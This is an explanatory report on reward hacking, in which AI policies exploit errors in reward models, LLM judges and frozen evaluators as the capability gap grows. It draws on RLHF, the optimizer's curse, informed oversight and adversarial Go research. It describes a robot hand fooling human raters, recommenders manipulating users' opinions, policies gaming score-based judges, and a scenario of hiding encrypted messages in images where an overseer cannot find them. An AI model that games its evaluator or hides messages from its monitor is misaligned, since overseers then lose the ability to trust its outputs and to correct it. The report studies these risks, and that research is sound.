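# The capability gap between an AI policy and the human model that scores it

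## The policy, the human model and the score

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their outputs. For example, a language model writes an answer, an *evaluator* gives it a score, and training shifts the model towards answers that score higher. The system being trained is called the *policy*. When a task has no answer key, such as summarizing a long report, the natural evaluator is a person. But people are slow and expensive, and training needs far more scores than they can supply, so developers often replace the person with a *human model*, a second AI system that predicts how a person would judge the work.

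The objection to this arrangement is that a policy more capable than the human model will find answers that score well because of the human model's errors, not because the work is good. This *exploitation* (also called reward hacking or overoptimization) should increase as the capability gap widens.

### Building a model of the human

The best-known recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break into three steps: collect feedback from people, fit a reward model to it, and optimize the policy against the reward model. In the usual version people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model is a language model whose output is a single number $r$ for each answer. Training adjusts it until the formula

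$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

matches the choices people made as closely as possible. Equal scores predict a coin flip, and a lead of one point predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Once fitted, the model can score answers that no person has ever looked at.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave an early general argument for this approach. The user does not have to rate every action the agent takes. The user also does not have to know how to do the task, as long as evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The paper explicitly states this condition as an assumption, and it holds for many tasks but not all.

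The other route skips the fitting, and a developer instead prompts an existing large language model (LLM) to act as judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives the judge a maths problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and asks for a Yes or No on whether the final answer is correct. The score is based on how much more weight the model puts on "Yes" than on "No", mapped to the range from 0 to 1. This judge is not strictly a human model, since nobody fitted it to human verdicts, but it can stand in for one in experiments because it has the same role and the same kind of weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that replacing human raters with an AI judge moves the problem rather than removing it, because the policy is then trained towards one model's approximation of what people value, including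 its blind spots.

The errors can be odd. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts a case from OpenAI in which a reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to comparable outputs that did not. As a result, the company's models started mentioning goblins.

### Why not keep the live human?

Cost is one reason to score a policy with a human model instead of a live person. Safety is another, and it explains why anyone would accept a model with known errors. If a live person supplies the score, the policy can raise it by changing the person.

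*Agent Incentives* (2021) considers a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on next. Posts that stir strong emotions may make the user's clicks easier to predict, so the system can earn more reward by shifting the user's mood. The paper gives an exact test for when such an incentive is possible, using a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that variable, to its reward. In this example, the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks.

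The designer can cut this path by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions, instead of for real clicks. Any change the posts cause in the actual user doesn't affect the prediction, so manipulating the user brings no reward. The system still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, and the objection about errors is based on that incentive.

Removing a policy's incentive to influence a person is weaker than removing the influence itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines influence as a change in how a person's reward function develops, compared with how it would have developed under a policy that does nothing. An objective creates an *incentive* to influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person's reward function. The method Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose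 in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* removes an agent's incentive to steer things like a user's political beliefs, but they accept that the agent may still shift those beliefs as a side effect. They have to assume that such accidental shifts are mostly harmless.

The source of the model's data also matters. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests learning the click model from users who have each seen only one post, so that earlier recommendations cannot have shaped their answers. If developers fit the model to users whom the system has already influenced, the incentive can return through the data. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem with the same sort of diagrams.

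The cleanest protection is therefore a *frozen evaluator*, one that nobody updates while the policy trains against it. In the scheme Leike and colleagues proposed, by contrast, the user keeps giving feedback and the reward model keeps learning alongside the policy. This lets the user correct the model's mistakes, but it also allows the policy to influence the user. Freezing the evaluator prevents the policy from changing it through the user, but also leaves the evaluator's mistakes uncorrected.

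### Optimizing against a judge of maths solutions

Maths is a convenient running example because researchers can hide the answer key from the training process. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026), a policy writes solutions to competition-style problems, and a smaller, frozen LLM acts as the judge, accepting or rejecting them. The judge votes eight times on each solution, and six acceptances give a reward of 0.75. The average reward is the *proxy score*, which training pushes up. The share of solutions whose final answer matches the key is the *reference score*, which the researchers measure but don't use for training. If the proxy score climbs while the reference score stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the judge.

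A wrong solution that the judge accepts is a *false positive*. In an example from Wang, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the policy has to find the total. It correctly works out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. The judge, which has several times as many parameters as the policy, gave this solution a score of 0.82 out of 1, high enough to accept it. Wang sets the acceptance threshold before training, at the level that passes 80% of correct solutions. Nothing about the answer looks like a trick.

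Two common methods get higher scores from a policy. *Best-of-n* samples $n$ solutions from the policy, without changing it, and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If the fluent wrong answer gets 0.82 and the best correct one gets 0.80, it keeps the wrong one. *Reinforcement learning* changes the policy itself. In Wang's version, the policy writes eight solutions to each of eight problems at every training step. The algorithm compares each solution's score with the average for its problem, then adjusts the policy to make above-average solutions more likely and below-average ones less likely. Over a hundred or more steps, a kind of solution that the policy hardly ever wrote at the start can become common.

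Researchers usually want to know how far this process has moved the policy, and for that they use the *KL distance* (for Kullback–Leibler):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

This distance is the average, over answers $y$ that the optimized policy $\pi$ writes, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer is under $\pi$ as under the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$. Zero means no change. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat means roughly that the policy's typical answers are now 2.7 times as likely as before. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of this distance from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

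For best-of-n no measurement is necessary. Rank all the answers the policy might give by the judge's score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. One random draw lands anywhere on that scale with equal chance, while the best of $n$ draws lands at rank $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

provided there are no ties. Ten samples come to 1.4 nats and a thousand to 5.9. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went as far as 60,000 samples, which is still only about 10 nats.

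They also warn against using KL distance to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much farther in KL distance than best-of-n does for the same gain in score, and a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds distance without changing either score. KL distance still works well as a measure within a single method.

### Measuring the gap

"More capable than the evaluator" sounds like a plain fact about two systems, but researchers measure it in at least three ways.

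The crudest measure of the gap is the *parameter ratio*, the number of parameters in one network divided by the number in the other. It is easy to look up, and it tracks ability reasonably well within one family of models. It doesn't account for how long each network trained or on what data.

*Elo ratings*, borrowed from chess, come from wins and losses. If the policy's rating exceeds the evaluator's by $\Delta$ points, the evaluator's expected chance of winning a contest between them is

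$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\Delta/400}}$$

which is 50% at no gap, 24% at 200 points and 9% at 400. This needs a contest that one side can win, for instance one where the first model hides a flaw in a program and the second inspects the code. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, keep two kinds of rating apart. General Elo reflects broad ability, and they take it from a public chatbot leaderboard. Domain Elo reflects skill at one particular contest, with separate ratings for the attacking and the overseeing role. A lead of 400 general points can turn into a large domain lead in one contest and almost none in another, so a gap "in Elo" means little until one knows which Elo. Some papers also rate only the policies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, have a fixed 32-billion-parameter evaluator compare the writing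 of different policies, which ranks the policies against each other but does not place the judges that trained them on the same scale.

The third measure is *task accuracy*, which compares how well the policy and the judge solve the same problems. It is the most direct of the three, but it doesn't quite measure the relevant skill, since the judge's job is to check solutions rather than write them.

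These measures can give different gaps for the same pair of models. One of Wang's policies has 1.5 billion parameters, about two and a half times as many as one of the judges, which has 0.6 billion. Yet on 200 held-out problems the policy solves 61% and the judge 58.5%, a difference of five problems that could easily be due to chance. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, even the direction of the gap depends on the measure. Their judge is smaller and generally weaker than the policy, but it solves about two thirds of the problems, slightly more than the policy does at the start. The gap in task accuracy is therefore negative at first and turns positive soon after training begins, because the policy is learning and the judge is frozen.

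Papers differ on the sign of the capability gap, and confusing their conventions reverses the meaning of the findings. This report follows Engels and colleagues, who count the gap as positive when the overseen system is the stronger one. Wang does the opposite, defining the parameter ratio as judge over policy and the "capability gap" as the judge's skill minus the policy's, so a larger gap means a stronger judge.

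Wang's formula measures the judge's skill by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, and the policy's skill by the share of problems it solves. It converts both to log-odds and takes the difference. For the pair above, this gives the judge a lead of about 0.4, even though the judge is smaller and solves slightly fewer problems. But random guessing would give a judge an AUC of 0.5, while it would let a policy solve almost nothing. The formula would therefore rate a judge that guesses at random above any policy that solves fewer than half its problems. It may still be useful for ranking pairs of models, but a difference of zero does not mean the judge and the policy are equally able.

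### Predicting the human and judging the work

"An accurate human model" can mean one that predicts what the person would say or one that can tell whether the work is any good. Suppose a tired teacher would glance at the solution about Randy's pictures and pass it. A model that perfectly predicts the teacher would pass it too, while a model that is good at judging arithmetic would fail it and so be a worse predictor of the teacher.

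Reward models learn the first ability. Casper and colleagues stress that these models train on human approval, which can differ from quality. In one example they cite, a robotic hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object, and people rated its attempts from two-dimensional renderings. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people, so a perfect model of their judgments would have rewarded it too. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which human evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, even with no time limit.

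A policy can therefore exploit two kinds of error. The human model may mispredict the person, or it may correctly predict a person's mistaken judgment. A better predictor reduces only the first kind. An experiment's reference score determines which of these errors it can detect. Gao and colleagues use a large "gold" reward model in place of the human and train smaller proxy models on its scores. Because the gold model is right by definition, any shortfall they measure is misprediction, and the experiment cannot detect human error. When the reference is an answer key, as in the maths experiments, an evaluator's mistake counts as a mistake whether or not a person would have made it too.

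Human ratings are enough to train and test a model that predicts human judgments. Testing whether a model can judge work correctly where people go wrong requires a source of truth more accurate than people, and no such source exists for most of the tasks that make a human model attractive.

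## Why a stronger policy should find more of the evaluator's errors

The argument starts from a fact about choosing that isn't specific to AI. Someone who estimates the value of several options, always with some error, and then picks the one with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, because overestimating an option can put it at the top. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, gave the effect that name and warned that their own field, decision analysis, did not understand it well.

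Their simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The overestimate comes from picking the option with the highest estimate.

### Choosing among noisy scores

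Three worthless options leave nothing to gain by choosing, whereas a policy's answers do differ in quality. So give each answer a true value $v$, normally distributed around zero with variance 1, and let the evaluator's score be

$$s = v + e$$

where the error $e$ is independent of $v$ and also has variance 1. Scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The expected score of a best-of-n winner is 1.41 times $m_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral, which for the maximum comes to

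$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx$$

with $\phi$ for the bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ for the area under it to the left of $x$. For a quick check there is a shortcut from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*: the value is close to $(0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4$ for any $n$ from 2 to 100 million. That is about 2.5 for 100 draws and just under 3.9 for 10,000. Multiplied by 1.41, the best of 100 answers scores about 3.5 and the best of 10,000 about 5.4.

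True value and error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so if we know only an answer's score, each accounts for half of it on average. The highest-scoring of 100 answers therefore has a true value of about 1.8, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 2.7. The score overstates the true value by the same amounts, so the overstatement and the true value both grow with more samples. Someone who cares only about the quality of the answer, and doesn't mind that the score overstates it, should still take the 10,000 samples.

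More search never hurts, even with a much worse evaluator, though most of it is wasted. If the error variance is 9 instead of 1, only a tenth of each score reflects true value, on average. The best of 100 options then scores about 7.9 and is worth 0.8, while the best of 10,000 scores about 12.2 and is worth 1.2. The optimizer's curse also weakens as the true values of the options move farther apart. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the simulated figures in their original paper.

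Their remedy is to adjust the estimates by Bayesian methods, which in this example means halving every score. The winning answer then no longer falls short of its score on average, but the same answer still wins because the ranking hasn't changed. The adjustment changes the choice only if the evaluator is less reliable on some answers than on others and somebody knows which. For instance, a score of 6 with an error variance of 4 should shrink to 1.2, while a score of 5 with an error variance of 1 should shrink only to 2.5, so the answer with the lower original score should win.

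So the optimizer's curse, in its textbook form, doesn't support the objection to human models. It predicts inflated scores, not worse work.

### Adding a rare exploit

The harmless result depends on the errors being normally distributed and independent of answer quality. Under those conditions, huge errors are so rare that the search almost never finds one, and answers with large errors are no worse than other answers. Learned evaluators also have flaws that a policy can exploit every time. For example, OpenAI's reward model for a "nerdy" personality gave answers extra credit for mentioning goblins.

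So add one more kind of answer to the mix. With probability $p = 1/10{,}000$ the policy writes an *exploit*, which scores 10 and has a true value of −5. An ordinary answer reaches a score of 10 less than once in a trillion draws, so the exploit wins whenever it turns up. The chance that it turns up at least once in $n$ samples is $1 - (1-p)^n$, and the expected true value of the winner is

$$V = (1-p)^n\, h_n - 5\left[1 - (1-p)^n\right]$$

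where $h_n$ is the value of the best ordinary answer, 1.8 for 100 samples and 2.7 for 10,000.

With 100 samples, the exploit appears 1.0% of the time and $V$ is about 1.7, almost the same as before. With 10,000, it appears 63.2% of the time and $V$ drops to about −2.2. The average proxy score rises from 3.6 to 8.3, so anyone who saw only the evaluator's scores would conclude that the extra samples had helped a great deal.

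The true value peaks at about 1.8 at roughly $n = 300$ samples and falls below zero a little after 4,000. Gao and colleagues measured curves with this rise and fall in real reward models. A test at low $n$ doesn't reveal the later fall, because an exploit that appears in one run out of a hundred barely changes the average.

### What capability changes

So far the example has increased optimization by drawing more samples from the same policy, while the policy's capability has stayed fixed. Greater capability matters here if a stronger policy writes exploits more often. Suppose one in every 100 of its answers is an exploit. Then 100 samples contain at least one exploit 63.4% of the time, and the expected true value is about −2.5. The weaker policy needed 10,000 samples to do the same damage.

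| Samples | True value, no exploit | Exploit in 1 of 10,000 answers | Exploit in 1 of 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 | −2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.6 | −5.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | −2.2 | −5.0 |

Whether the exploit wins depends roughly on the product $np$. The exploit rarely wins while $np$ is far below 1, and usually wins once $np$ passes 1. A hundredfold increase in $p$ therefore reduces the safety margin as much as a hundredfold increase in $n$. Increasing $p$ also lowers the best result anyone can get by tuning $n$. With an exploit in one of every 100 answers, the ideal number of samples is about seven, and the winning answer is worth only about 0.55.

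Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same weakness. If training maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL distance, the ideal end point is a policy that writes each answer $y$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{init}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

so a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and a stronger pull towards high scores. Take $\beta = 2$ and the original exploit, the one in 10,000. Its weight goes up by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, which makes it 1.1% of the trained policy's answers. The average true value is a modest 0.4. Halve $\beta$ and the factor becomes $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Exploits are now 45% of all answers and the average true value is −1.7. If $\beta$ instead stays at 2 but the initial policy writes exploits once in 100 answers, they end up at 54%, with an average true value of −2.5. A penalty that kept the weaker policy out of trouble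 fails for the stronger one, even though nobody has touched the penalty or the evaluator.

The example somewhat understates the stronger policy's ability, because it adds an exploit without improving the policy's ordinary answers. Suppose those answers also improve by 5 points on average, a large gain when the standard deviation of true value is 1. The best of 100 ordinary answers now scores about 8.5. That is still below the exploit's 10, so the exploit wins nearly every time it appears, and the expected true value of the chosen answer is about −0.5. If the improvement is 8 points instead, the best ordinary answer scores about 11.5, the exploit almost never wins, and the chosen answer has a true value of nearly 10.

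The outcome therefore depends on whether honest work or exploits raise the policy's score faster. A weak evaluator may offer more exploits, and it may also fail to give better work a better score. A judge that scores from 0 to 1, like the maths judges described earlier, can't give any solution more than 1. If it also can't tell a brilliant solution from a decent one, scores for honest work stop rising long before the work stops improving. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes an extreme case in which one system writes answers and a second tries to tell them from human ones. If the second system can assess grammar but not content, training will only teach the first to be grammatical.

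We should expect $p$ to rise with capability partly because finding errors takes ingenuity. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to play video games for points. If it finds glitches that yield very high scores, it will switch to exploiting them and ignore the game its designers cared about, and a smarter system is better at finding glitches. The ingenuity that lets it find new solutions also lets it find new loopholes. Some exploits also take skill to carry out. For example, a policy that writes broken sentences can't write a persuasive false proof.

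But greater capability can also lower $p$. In the maths example, an exploit is a wrong solution that the judge accepts, and a policy that gets 95% of problems right produces few wrong solutions. Those few could still be so much more convincing that the judge accepts more of them in total than it would from a weaker policy, but arithmetic alone can't show whether they are.

### The premises

The example only works because it assumes several things about the evaluator and about training, and each of them can fail in practice.

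Every learned evaluator has errors, but an error matters only if the policy's search reaches it. Best-of-n will almost never find an exploit that the initial policy would write once in $10^{30}$ answers. Reinforcement learning can do better, since it can reach an unlikely answer through a series of more likely ones, each scoring a little higher than the last. An exploit with no such path will stay out of reach for much longer. The length of the task also matters. With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are $10^{20}$ possible plans, and the evaluator has to be roughly right about all the ones the search might visit.

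Something must also locate the errors, but it needn't be the policy's own reasoning. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, notes that the adversary may be a fairly stupid optimization process such as gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. A policy can come to mention goblins without any representation of the reward model. It mentions one by chance, gets a higher score and becomes slightly more likely to mention another. Exploitation can therefore appear in systems far too weak to plan it. A capable policy may also work out what the evaluator likes and aim for it, which would raise $p$ much faster than trial and error.

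FAR.AI distinguishes this ability to exploit a helper system from the *incentive* to do so, and rates various training schemes on both. It rates the ability as medium and the incentive as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, because training selects for a high score from the helper. For learning by imitating demonstrations, it also rates the ability as medium, but the incentive as low, because training rewards matching the data, and the worst analogue of exploitation is memorizing the data too closely. These ratings are subjective, but they illustrate that a large capability gap is harmless if nothing pushes the policy towards the weaker system's score. That pressure can be indirect. Developers who use an auditing tool only to check finished models are still selecting for models that pass if they abandon every training run that fails the check and adjust the next one.

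The last premise is that nobody *corrects* the evaluator in time. If people keep checking the policy's answers and retraining the reward model on the bad ones, the reward model may stop scoring an exploit highly before the exploit becomes common. FAR.AI grants that this helps, but sees a significant risk that the policy will exploit the reward model faster than people can supply corrections, or learn to fool the people too. A frozen human model is never corrected, so an exploit keeps working until training ends.

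A developer can partly correct for the evaluator's errors even if the evaluator is frozen. In the worked example, the exploit scores 10, which ordinary answers almost never reach, so discarding every answer that scores above 7 would remove it. This works well when exploits score far higher than ordinary answers. But an exploit that scored 5.5 would pass the cutoff and still beat the best ordinary answer in most runs of 100 samples, and it would look like an ordinary answer with a slightly lucky score.

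### Aiming at the evaluation or at the work

Some alignment researchers think it is a mistake to build an agent whose goal is to get a high evaluation, however good the evaluator is.

They illustrate this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school, and who can somehow choose what he will care about. In one version, *value-child*, he cares about working hard and behaving well. In the other, *evaluation-child*, he cares about how highly his mental model of his mother would rate his plans. (The second version matches the human-model arrangement closely. The boy consults a model, so he has no need to work on his actual mother.)

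At first, evaluation-child and value-child both do their homework, and nobody can tell them apart. Then evaluation-child gets a little smarter and notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher when they involve spending time near the gym teacher. He starts to study a little less and spend a little more time around the gym. Later, when he is far more intelligent than she is, he inspects his model of her as a programmer might inspect someone else's code. He discovers that if he writes a certain string of scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child may be just as clever, but he has no reason to look for such a trick because he cares about working hard, and scribbling on a blackboard doesn't count.

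The gym teacher and the blackboard are examples of the two kinds of error described earlier. The crush is a real bias in the mother, but the ten million may be only a flaw in the model of her.

The researchers conclude from the story that Evaluation-child hasn't made a mistake by his own standards. He wanted high ratings and got them, so becoming smarter won't lead him back to his schoolwork. They add that the design sets two parts of one system against each other, because the agent looks for plans that fool the evaluator while the evaluator tries not to be fooled. The designers therefore need an evaluator that isn't fooled by any plan the agent can think of. The researchers doubt that anyone could build one, even by keeping it somewhat smarter than the agent.

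They also notice that the difficulty hardly depends on the goal. A powerful enough search would find plans that fool an evaluator of diamond-making plans, just as it would for an evaluator of plans for human happiness, even though happiness is much harder to define. They take this as a sign that the problem comes from optimizing for evaluations rather than from the complexity of human values.

This argument doesn't rule out ordinary planning. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation, and the day may be a little less fun than he expected because of the optimizer's curse. With only five options, he is at the low-$n$ end of the table. He would be in evaluation-child's position only if his one aim in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun possible.

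An obvious objection is that the mother can't write "cares about hard work" directly into value-child's head. She can only praise and punish what she sees, which may mislead her. She might end up with a boy who values *difficult* things, so he signs up for ever harder courses and his grades keep falling. Similarly, a developer who wants an agent to value diamonds, but mistakes a few pictures of diamonds for real ones during training, may get an agent that values pictures of diamonds. On this view, the conflict between the agent and the evaluator has moved back into training, where the designer's judgments shape the agent's values. The story seems free of conflict only because it leaves the designer out. If the instilled values are wrong, a capable agent will pursue them just as hard as evaluation-child pursues ratings.

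Defenders of value-child answer that an agent's values don't have to be perfect. A person whose love for his mother sometimes wavers still loves her, and an agent with slightly wrong values has no particular reason to make them more wrong. An agent that values diamonds would even try to avoid fooling itself, since a plan that only seems to produce diamonds doesn't produce any. Critics say an evaluator doesn't have to be right about every conceivable plan either, as long as the agent can't find the plans the evaluator gets wrong.

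The critics seem right that direct values do not eliminate the problem of errors in the training signal, but the length of the search for those errors still differs. Training lasts for a limited number of steps, and people can examine the result before they use it. An agent that wants a high evaluation keeps searching with all its ability for as long as it runs, so its $n$ in the worked example keeps growing.

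It's unclear whether a policy trained on a human model's scores will learn to aim at the score or just learn the behaviour that scores well. When developers use human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for example, the policy may simply learn to do backflips, with no notion of a judge. The selection argument applies in either case, because it requires only that high-scoring behaviour become more common. But a widening capability gap should matter most if the policy does come to aim at the score, because it would then also use its own intelligence to search for high-scoring behaviour.

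### When the evaluator is the stronger system

Making the evaluator smarter than the policy may not stop exploitation, so the capability gap may not be the only cause. In their work on the problem of *informed oversight*, Taylor and colleagues observe that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect, a point they credit to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. For example, a program that writes novels may be much less intelligent than the person who judges its work, and still be able to copy an existing novel and reword it so that a text search finds nothing. The judge would spot the copying at once with the two books side by side, but would first have to know which book to compare.

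A short formal account comes from jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*. A strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A produces an output $y$, which is really worth $U(y)$, and receives the reward $B(y)$, which is B's estimate of that worth. The estimate has to be *efficient relative to A*, which roughly means that A has no way of telling in which direction it is wrong. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}_A[U(y)] = B(y)$$

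for every $y$ that A could produce, where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the expected value given everything A knows. If this holds, the output with the highest reward is also the one A has most reason to think is best, so A gains nothing by departing from honest effort. B may still be wrong, even often, as long as A can't predict the errors. (The condition is stricter than it needs to be. It would be enough for B to rank the outputs in the same order as A's expectations would.)

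General intelligence doesn't guarantee this, because A may work something out while producing $y$ that B never does. Suppose a Sudoku grid has many valid completions, and A's task is to fill in part of it so that the rest can still be completed. A can solve the whole puzzle and submit part of its solution. B is better at Sudoku but sees only that part. B can find solutions of its own, but most of them won't match A's entries, so B can't use them to tell whether those entries fit into any solution.

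Cryptography makes the gap between doing a task and checking it as wide as one likes. A one-way function, such as SHA-256, is easy to compute and practically impossible to run backwards. Suppose A has to output the result of applying the function to an input that begins with 111. A can pick such an input and compute the answer in a fraction of a second, but B can't tell the answer from a random string, however clever B is. The opposite task, in which A may output anything except a string made from a short input of that kind, is worse for safety, because A can easily break the rule and B can't detect it. In a practical example from Taylor and colleagues, A draws pictures of cats and B has to make sure that A isn't passing messages to an accomplice. If A encrypts a message with the accomplice's public key and hides it in the least significant bits of the image, where B expects random noise,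 B has no way of finding it.

These cases are artificial, and not all of them lead to exploitation. In the first one-way-function task, B can't reward good work, but this gives A no incentive to do harm. Undetectable messages do harm only if something else leads A to send them, since B gives a picture the same score with or without a message. The plagiarized novel is more dangerous because copying an excellent book probably scores higher than A's own honest attempt. The informed oversight problem therefore produces the rise and fall in the worked example only when the bad answer also scores higher than the honest one.

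Still, the gap in these cases should be understood as B's lack of information about how A produced a particular output. jessicat considers supplying that information by letting B see A's thought process as well as the output, but this requires B to understand something about how A's mind works. A frozen evaluator has a further disadvantage because it learns nothing during training, while the policy accumulates information about it from thousands of scores.

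Go offers evidence from real systems, and strength at Go is easy to measure. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human, and training them took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponents are not good Go players, since human amateurs beat them.

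So KataGo beats the best humans, the trained opponent beats KataGo, and an amateur beats the trained opponent. A single strength rating can't represent this cycle, so the Elo gaps defined earlier can mislead. The trained opponent is far weaker than KataGo when both are rated by games against people, so anyone using that measure would have predicted that it couldn't exploit KataGo.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and none held up against newly trained opponents. The defences were training KataGo on positions taken from the known attack, running nine rounds of attack and defence, and building a program on a different kind of neural network. The two kinds of extra training protected well against attacks used in the training. But after the nine rounds, a new opponent won 81% of its games using less than 5% of the computing power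 that had gone into the defended program.

The analogy to a human model is loose because KataGo was playing Go, not scoring anyone's work. But Go should have favoured the defender. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves, and an opponent can only place stones or pass, which leaves far fewer options than free text. If great strength on average doesn't make a Go program reliable in the worst case, it would be optimistic to expect that reliability from a judge of essays.

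A stronger evaluator probably still has fewer errors that a policy can find. The defended program was harder to beat when it searched longer before each move, and FAR.AI notes that pre-training, which makes image classifiers more capable, also makes them harder to fool. The Go results show only that many errors can remain, and that a weak system can find them with enough practice against one fixed target.

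The selection argument proves that if the evaluator stays fixed, if the policy can produce a bad answer that outscores its best honest work, and if selection on the score keeps getting stronger, then the bad answer is eventually selected and the true value falls. The proof doesn't establish how soon this happens, and it doesn't involve the capability gap. To bring in the gap, we have to assume that $p$, the frequency of exploits, rises as the policy becomes more capable relative to the evaluator. There are at least two alternatives. $p$ might depend on the policy's ability alone, in which case a better evaluator won't help much. Or it might depend mainly on how long the policy has trained against this particular evaluator, as the Go results suggest, in which case even a weak policy will eventually find exploits. The three assumptions imply different results when researchers strengthen either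 the policy or the evaluator and hold the other fixed.

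## Experiments that vary the strength of policy and evaluator

If exploitation depends on the capability gap, making the policy stronger should cause the same kind of damage as making the evaluator weaker. If it depends on the policy's ability alone, a better evaluator shouldn't help much. If it depends on how long the policy has trained against one particular evaluator, the length of training should matter more than the strength of either system. Two studies from 2022 and two from October 2026 test these predictions most directly, and their results don't all agree.

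### Reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters

Gao and colleagues measured the first detailed curves. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the rest for testing. They dropped two smaller proxies that did little better than chance. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy from the GPT-3 family against each remaining proxy and scored the results with the gold model, on a scale where the initial policy gets zero.

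The gold score rises and then falls. If $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, the gold score $R$ under best-of-n follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and under reinforcement learning it follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The researchers found both formulas by fitting various functional forms to the data, not by deriving them from theory. In each, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly it curves back down.

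For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at the peak, $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The score there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One caption in the paper gives the height as $\alpha/2\beta$, but that is the location.) The score returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the value of $d$ at the peak and four times the KL distance.

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$. It reaches zero at

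$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and since $\alpha - \beta \ln d$ equals $\beta$ at that point, the height is $\beta d$. The score returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. This formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for policies that have hardly moved, as the researchers point out.

A hypothetical example shows how strongly the peak depends on $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-n peaks at a gold score of 1 when $d = 2$, a KL distance of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. Halving $\beta$ moves the peak to $d = 4$ and raises its gold score to 2. Reaching that peak would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples, which is more than anyone would draw, so in practice best-of-n would no longer overoptimize. Under reinforcement learning, the peak's KL distance grows exponentially with $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering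 $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.

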